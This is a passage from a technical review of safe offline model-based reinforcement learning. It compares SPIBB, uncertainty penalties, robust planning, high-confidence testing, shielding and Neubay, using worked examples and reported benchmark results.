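Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe this as reducing exploitation, but they measure only prediction accuracy and ensemble disagreement. They train no policy in the corrected model and report no returns. A maze of 100 cells with four actions has up to 400 transitions, so an accuracy of 97.2% leaves about 11 errors. Ten of these might do no harm if they were in a dead end, but a single opening predicted where there is a wall could still mislead a planner if it were on a short route to the goal. Disagreement is also not always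 a good guide to errors. In two tasks with continuous states, spreading the questions evenly worked better than choosing them by disagreement in one of the two settings tested.

### Offline training on very large logs

Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*, train policies inside a learned model using logs of up to 100 million transitions. The model predicts the result of several actions at once, and simulated rollouts can cover more than 100 steps. On long robotic manipulation tasks, their method gives the best results among the offline model-based algorithms they compare.

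The policy stays close to the logged behaviour. A network first learns to imitate the action sequences in the log. The policy then draws several sequences from this network and chooses the one with the highest estimated value. It uses no uncertainty penalty, because the model should rarely have to predict the result of an action unlike those in the log.

This limits how much a single overestimate can change the policy. Suppose the imitating network proposes one bad sequence 1% of the time, and Q wrongly rates it above all others. With eight independent draws, the bad sequence appears at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^8 ≈ 0.08, so the policy takes it about 8% of the time. A planner free to choose any sequence would take it every time. This method's success shows that a learned model can be useful for long tasks, but not that an unrestricted policy would be safe in the same model.

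## Corrections, and what they show about the cause

Researchers have proposed many changes to make plug-in planning safer. Most change one part of the method and leave the logs unchanged, so the results also help identify the cause of the failure.

### Copying the behaviour policy at rare pairs

Laroche and colleagues call their algorithm SPIBB, short for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping. The user sets a threshold N∧, and the new policy π must copy the behaviour policy at every state-action pair with a lower count:

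π(a|s) = β(a|s) if N(s,a) < N∧.

In each state, the remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that reach the threshold. The program then evaluates the new policy in the maximum-likelihood model, updates the choice of actions, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. A second version lets the new policy take a rare action less often than the behaviour policy does, but never more often.

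The table shows one such step in a state with 100 logged visits and a threshold of 5, assuming that an unvisited action gets the lowest possible value.

| Action | Count | Estimated value | Behaviour policy | Plug-in planning | Copying | Capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 0.5 | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 21 | 0.6 | 20% | 0% | 95% | 97% |
| C | 3 | 0.9 | 3% | 100% | 3% | 3% |
| D | 0 | none | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

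In the eleven-action problem with one trial of each rare action, copying returns the behaviour policy, worth 0.46. Capping drops the rare actions that failed and leaves the probability of each one that succeeded at 1%. The resulting policy is worth 0.496 on average, compared with 0.24 for plug-in planning and 0.5 for the best policy.

The threshold also gives some protection over many steps. If an action has a high count and often leads to a state, the log must contain many visits to that state. The estimated value of following the behaviour policy from that state is therefore based on many logged continuations, even if individual actions along the way are rare.

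Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy from the copying version is worse than the behaviour policy by at most

ζ = [4V_max/(1 − γ)] × √[(2/N∧) log(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)] − [ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(β, M̂)].

The last bracket is the apparent gain. Unlike the guarantee for plug-in planning, this one does not require a minimum count for every pair, because the user chooses N∧. But it is too loose to be informative at the thresholds used in practice. In the gridworld, with V_max = 1, δ = 0.05 and a threshold of 5, the first term is about 256, while the behaviour policy's value is only 0.4, so the evidence that low thresholds work is experimental.

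### Results of copying and capping

In the gridworld, Laroche and colleagues tried thresholds from 5 to 100. Both versions were safe by the 1%-CVaR at every log size, except that copying with a low threshold fell slightly short on logs of ten trajectories. Capping was one of the two best methods on average, and copying was not far behind. With a threshold of 20, both were more conservative on small logs but came close to the optimum on large ones.

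Every method learned from the same logs, and SPIBB plans with the same maximum-likelihood model as plug-in planning. Restricting the planner's choices at low-count pairs was enough to remove the catastrophic runs, which is strong evidence that those runs begin at such pairs. The evidence doesn't completely isolate the effect of pairs seen once or twice, because the copying version also keeps good actions that are missing from the log.

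The success of capping also suggests that overestimates do more harm than underestimates. A capped policy still drops an action when its unreliable estimate is low, and ignores the estimate only when it is high. If errors in both directions were equally harmful, capping should do worse than copying, but it did better in most of the experiments. This fits the explanation that planning fails by selecting actions whose values happen to be overestimated.

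When a uniformly random policy collected the gridworld logs, copying did slightly better than capping. Laroche and colleagues explain that dropping actions on weak evidence is likely to help only if most rare actions are bad. With these logs, neither version was completely safe at a threshold of 10 or less and with at most 20 trajectories.

In the randomly generated problems, the value of the correction depended on the behaviour policy. When that policy was very good (quality 0.9), SPIBB was the only method whose worst 1% of runs Laroche and colleagues counted as safe, allowing for small losses within the margin. When it was poor (quality 0.1), plug-in planning did well from the start, while both versions of SPIBB were too cautious on small logs and caught up only on larger ones, because copying a bad policy where data are scarce preserves its mistakes. Capping has a similar drawback in the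 eleven-action problem if one of the rare actions has a true success rate of 90%. Plug-in planning then has an average value of 0.58, compared with about 0.50 for capping.

Laroche and colleagues also tested copying with a neural network, in a helicopter task with nine combinations of thrust. Since exact states never repeat, they replaced the count with a sum of similarities to logged states in which the helicopter took the same action. A threshold of zero gives ordinary deep Q-learning, which did worse than the behaviour policy on average over 300 runs and got the worst possible score in its worst 10% of runs. Every threshold of 1 or more beat the behaviour policy on average, and thresholds of 8 or more also beat it in the worst 10% of runs. The method has no explicit model, so the result concerns poorly supported value estimates in general, but it shows that copying also works when values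 are not stored in a table.

### A budget for changes

A fixed threshold treats a pair with four observations very differently from one with five. Nadjahi and colleagues replace it with a budget ε for each state:

Σ e(s,a) |π(a|s) − β(a|s)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over actions and e(s,a) is an error bound that shrinks as the count grows. Changing the probability of a rare action uses up much of the budget, while changing that of a common one costs little. Their faster algorithm, Approx-Soft-SPIBB, takes probability from the action with the lowest estimated value and gives it to the one that offers the largest gain per unit of error. It continues until the budget runs out or only the best action is left.

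In the eleven-action example, suppose exactly one rare action, the lucky one, succeeded in the log. If the error e is 1/√N, it is 0.105 for the familiar action, which has 90 trials, and 1 for each rare action. Moving probability from a failed action to the familiar one gains 0.5/0.105 ≈ 4.7 in estimated value per unit of error, while moving it to the lucky action gains 1/1 = 1. The algorithm therefore strengthens the familiar action first. With a budget of 0.05, the policy's true value rises from 0.46 to 0.478. With a budget of 0.5, the algorithm can also move 36 percentage points of probability from the familiar action to the lucky one, and the true value drops to 0.35.

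Nadjahi and colleagues presented this method as provably safe. Their main proof assumes that uncertainty does not grow too quickly along a trajectory. Specifically, the average error at the next state-action pair must be at most κ times the error at the current one, for some κ below 1/γ. Scholl and colleagues disproved this assumption with a simple example in which a state has one action, which leads to one of n final states with equal probability. Suppose n = 4 and the log contains 100 visits to the first state and 25 to each final state. If errors are proportional to 1/√N, the error doubles, but at γ = 0.95 the assumption limits growth to a factor of about 1.05. Even with two final states, the assumption fails whenever γ is above about 0.71.

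The problem also arises outside contrived cases. Scholl and colleagues searched the randomly generated problems and found no behaviour policy and log that satisfied the assumption at any discount factor above 0.6. A second theorem by Nadjahi and colleagues avoids this assumption by requiring that the new policy choose actions at least as good, on average, as the behaviour policy's. But its proof applies an inequality for averages of independent observations to values computed from the model, which are not such averages.

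Scholl and colleagues repaired this second proof by using averages of the logged returns instead and adding a matching constraint to the algorithm. If the returns are independent, the loss is at most εG_max/(1 − γ) with probability at least 1 − δ, where G_max bounds the size of any return. The corrected algorithm performed almost as well as the original, so the missing proof does not mean the original was dangerous in practice. The SPIBB variant that did best in both of their benchmarks counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget. Like capping, it has no proof of safety, and its success again suggests that the harmful errors are the ones that make rare actions look good.

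### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

Another approach leaves the planner free to choose any action but makes poorly sampled ones look worse. Reward-adjusted planning, which Scholl and colleagues trace to Petrik and colleagues, replaces each estimated reward with

R̂(s,a) − κ/√N(s,a).

In the gridworld, this worked very well only at κ = 0.003, where its average was one of the two best, although some runs on small logs were still catastrophic. At 0.002 or less it behaved like plug-in planning, and at 0.004 or more the agent stayed near the centre of the grid instead of going to the goal.

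These numbers can't be on the same scale as the formula above. At γ = 0.95, a penalty of at most 0.004 per step adds up to at most 0.08, which is too little to outweigh a goal worth 0.4 even under the behaviour policy. Laroche and colleagues probably multiplied the penalty by a further factor in their program, so the value 0.003 means little outside that program.

The narrow range is easier to understand from a small example. The delivery robot can take a main road that reaches the goal in ten steps, for a reward of 1. The side road appears once in the log, and on that occasion it led straight to the goal. The robot can also wait at the junction. Suppose the log contains 400 trials of each step on the main road and 10,000 of waiting. The penalised values are then

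- side road: 1 − κ,
- main road: 0.63 − 0.40κ,
- waiting forever: −0.20κ.

The robot takes the main road only if κ is between about 0.62 and 3.1. A smaller penalty leaves the side road looking best, and a larger one makes waiting look best, because the penalty applies again at every step. With a quarter of the data, the penalties on the main road and on waiting double, and no value of κ makes the robot take the main road. It switches directly from the side road to waiting at about 1.7. SPIBB with a threshold of 5 would keep the robot on the main road with either log.

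The settings that Scholl and colleagues chose support the same conclusion. The best κ was 0.05 in the random problems and 2 in Wet Chicken, while the best threshold for SPIBB changed only from 10 to 7. Part of the difference comes from the size of the rewards, since κ is in units of reward and the threshold is a count, but a user with only logged data still cannot run the search that finds the right κ.

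In a broader comparison by Scholl and colleagues, methods that penalise uncertain actions generally had the best averages, especially with large logs, while methods that restrict the policy usually had the best 1%-CVaR. R-MIN, a penalty method, gives the lowest possible value to every state-action pair seen three times or fewer, which extends pessimistic filling from unvisited pairs to rare ones. A penalty can be too small to offset a very lucky estimate, whereas a restriction applies however high the action's estimated value.

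A more elaborate penalty, DUIPI, estimates the variance of each action's value by tracing the model's uncertainty through the value updates, then subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. Scholl and colleagues included it in their test of guarantees on Wet Chicken, where the behaviour policy is worth 29.5 and their corrected budget method guarantees 21.5. They ran the budget method with two error bounds, one based only on counts and one that also uses the variance of the returns.

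| Steps in the log | Budget, counts only: 1%-CVaR | Budget, with variance: 1%-CVaR | DUIPI: 1%-CVaR | DUIPI: guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

With half a million steps of data, DUIPI guaranteed a clear improvement on the behaviour policy. With up to 50,000 steps, it only reproduced the behaviour policy without its random actions. Its guarantee is less rigorous than the other because it ignores correlations between estimates and assumes that values follow a normal distribution.

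### Planning for the worst plausible model

Robust planning chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across all models statistically compatible with the log. This removes overestimates almost by definition, so it should work well if overestimates were the only problem.

In the gridworld, it did worse than plug-in planning even on average, and Laroche and colleagues report that its worst runs were too bad to appear on their plot. The agent stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were most plentiful and the possible error was smallest, and never went for the goal. The paper's definition of a plausible model suggests why. With 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.1, an action with 1,000 observations may earn up to 0.22 less per step than estimated from the log. Over ten steps, the discounted loss is about 1.8, far more than the 0.63 that the goal is worth at that distance.

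A policy can therefore fall below the behaviour policy even when its own value is not overestimated. This can happen when the planner underestimates the route the behaviour policy takes more than it underestimates a useless alternative. SPIBB avoids this because it measures caution by distance from the behaviour policy, so its most cautious choice is to keep that policy unchanged. Robust planning, at its most cautious, picks the policy with the best worst case, which may still be a poor policy.

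Petrik and colleagues recognised the difficulty and proposed maximising the worst-case improvement over the behaviour policy instead. They proved that this problem is NP-hard, so an efficient exact algorithm probably doesn't exist. Laroche and colleagues left the approximate version out of their benchmarks, partly because it was too slow to test over many runs.

### Testing a candidate before deployment

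A user can also try to catch the planner's mistakes after it has produced a policy. High-confidence policy improvement uses logged trajectories to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate policy's value, and deploys the candidate only if the bound is high enough. Otherwise it keeps the behaviour policy. As in the mail-order study, the test should use data held back from the planner.

Testing a candidate policy is difficult because the behaviour policy produced the test data. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each trajectory by the ratio of its probability under the candidate to its probability under the behaviour policy. Suppose the candidate always takes one particular action in each of ten steps, and the behaviour policy takes that action half the time. On average, only one trajectory in 1,024 matches the candidate's actions throughout, and it gets a weight of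 1,024. A test set of 1,000 trajectories contains about one such trajectory on average and has a 38% chance of containing none. The lower bound has to allow for this much variation, so a good candidate will usually fail a strict test. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that the amount of data required grows exponentially with the number of steps.

In their gridworld, the method was nearly safe. It was more cautious than plug-in planning on small logs and slightly better on large ones, but stayed well below the optimum. The best δ they found was 0.9. If δ is the accepted probability of error, as elsewhere in their paper, even this performance came from a test with only 10% confidence.

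Robust planning and reward-adjusted planning are also supposed to include a safety test based on the model's error bounds. No policy passed this test in the experiments of Laroche and colleagues, who reported the policies' results anyway. A user who followed the test would have kept the behaviour policy in every run, and so would have had neither the losses nor the gains of these two methods.

### Adding knowledge that the log lacks

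If low counts are the problem, pooling data from state-action pairs known to have the same transition probabilities should help. Engelen and colleagues do this in SPIBB, using the pooled observations both to estimate those probabilities and to decide whether the count reaches the threshold.

Engelen and colleagues compared SPIBB with sharing to ordinary SPIBB on five benchmarks, with 1,024 runs for each log size and usually a threshold of 200. In the gridworld and a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, sharing reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100. But in three of the benchmarks, the worst runs fell below the behaviour policy, and the losses were larger with sharing than without. They explain that, with sharing, one wrong estimate affects many state-action pairs.

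For example, suppose a factory has ten identical pumps, the log contains two trials of each at high speed, and the threshold is 5. Without sharing, SPIBB copies the operators for every pump. With sharing, there are 20 trials, so the planner is free to choose. There is a 5.8% chance that at least 14 of those trials pass without a breakdown, in which case it wrongly picks high speed for all ten pumps. Plug-in planning without sharing would wrongly pick high speed for 2.5 pumps on average, but almost never for all ten.

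Engelen and colleagues write that sharing is guaranteed to do at least as well as ordinary SPIBB, but their own worst runs contradict this if it refers to actual performance. They point out that every loss stayed within the margin the theory allows. In rock-paper-scissors, that margin was about 41 points at a threshold of 200, which is more than the largest possible gap between two policies (40 points) if each of the 20 rounds is worth one point either way. Raising the threshold to 1,000 reduced the losses and kept most of the saving in data.

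A second technique in the same paper removes actions before learning begins. The planner can discard an action without any data if its best possible outcome is worse than the worst possible outcome of another action in the same state. This requires knowing the rewards and which transitions are possible. In two benchmarks, it reduced the amount of data needed by a factor of about 100. A more exact version is not yet practical, since one solver took six hours to check a single pair in the gridworld and another had not finished after twelve.

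Galesloot and colleagues instead use knowledge about danger. The user lists the unsafe states, the target states and the possible transitions. The program computes an interval for each transition probability and finds, for every action, the worst-case chance of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. A shield then blocks the actions for which this chance is too low. If it blocks an action that the behaviour policy sometimes takes, it spreads that action's probability evenly over the permitted ones. SPIBB then runs as usual with the remaining actions.

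The experiments used four benchmarks with 1,000 runs each. In most cases, the shield improved both the average and the 1%-CVaR on small logs. The effect was largest in a simplified Pac-Man game with about 118,000 states, where the worst 1% of runs with the shield did better than the average run without it. In Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it, shielded policies learned from small logs rarely fell into a hole but did not reach the goal.

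Most of the help on small logs must come from the user's knowledge. In the random problems, an interval based on N observations extends about 2.2/√N to either side of the estimate, so with 3 observations it covers the whole range from 0 to 1, and narrowing it to 0.2 on either side takes about 121. The shield also changes the policy that SPIBB falls back on, which is half random in three of the four benchmarks. Part of the improvement therefore comes from removing the behaviour policy's own dangerous actions, not from correcting the planner's errors.

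Still, worst-case reasoning works better in the shield than in robust planning, because the shield uses it only to rule out actions, and expected reward determines the choice among the rest. But the shield can block a valuable action that carries a small risk, and Galesloot and colleagues found no single safety threshold that suited both small and large datasets.

### Choosing among samples of logged behaviour

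The action-chunk method of Park and colleagues is a looser form of capping. It draws several action sequences from a network trained to imitate the data and picks the one with the highest estimated value. With m draws, the policy can take a sequence at most m times as often as the network proposes it. In the eleven-action problem, applying this rule to eight draws from the behaviour policy gives an average value of 0.47, slightly above the behaviour policy's 0.46.

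This method needs no counts, which makes it practical for robots. But the limit doesn't depend on how much data supports a sequence, so it restricts a rare sequence even if a million trials have shown that sequence to be the best. More draws relax the limit for good and bad sequences alike, and with very many draws the method becomes unrestricted maximisation again.

### Training over many plausible models

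All these methods add some form of caution about poorly supported actions. Ni and colleagues argue that offline learning does not always need this caution. Neubay, their method for training a policy that keeps adapting after deployment, treats an ensemble of 100 networks as a sample of plausible environments and uses one network to simulate each trajectory.

Neubay had the highest average score on 7 of 33 logs of simulated robot tasks, although only 3 of these leads were statistically significant. It averaged 80.1 on the D4RL walking and running tasks, close to the best cautious method's 83.6. Shrinking its ensemble lowered this average to 71.6 with 20 networks and 65.9 with 5, which suggests that covering many plausible environments matters.

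The most direct test of the argument adds a reward penalty to Neubay and leaves the rest unchanged. The table shows average scores for different penalty strengths, excluding tasks where the method never scores.

| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking and running (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
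| Robotic hand (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

No penalty improves the average by more than 0.3 points, and strong penalties usually make results worse. This is good evidence against penalising uncertainty everywhere by default, but weaker evidence that a user who wants to avoid falling below the behaviour policy can do without caution.

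One reason is that the averages hide large differences between logs. On the medium Hopper log, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2, about the same as the clone's, to 105.8. The gains were also smallest where one would most expect plug-in planning to fail. Ni and colleagues found Neubay among the best methods on 10 of the 18 logs with low quality or moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. On the maze tasks, most of which are in the narrow-coverage group, Neubay averaged 28.8 and the best model-based competitor averaged 64.9.

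Neubay's own safeguards include cutting simulations short where the networks disagree too much and mixing logged steps into training. Ni and colleagues describe a large share of logged steps as a softened regulariser that keeps the policy from relying too heavily on the model, and this share is one of the settings they tuned in the real environment.

Averaging over plausible models also does not by itself stop a planner from choosing an action whose estimated value is too high by luck. Suppose that, before any data, all success rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After one successful trial, a rare action's expected success rate is 2/3, which is still higher than the familiar action's 1/2. In the eleven-action problem, a planner that uses these expected rates to make a single choice does exactly as badly as plug-in planning. To do better, it needs either a prior that a competent operator's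 rare actions are mostly bad or the chance to try the action and switch if it fails. Ni and colleagues recommend their method for settings that allow such adaptation, and suggest restoring the penalties where safety is critical.
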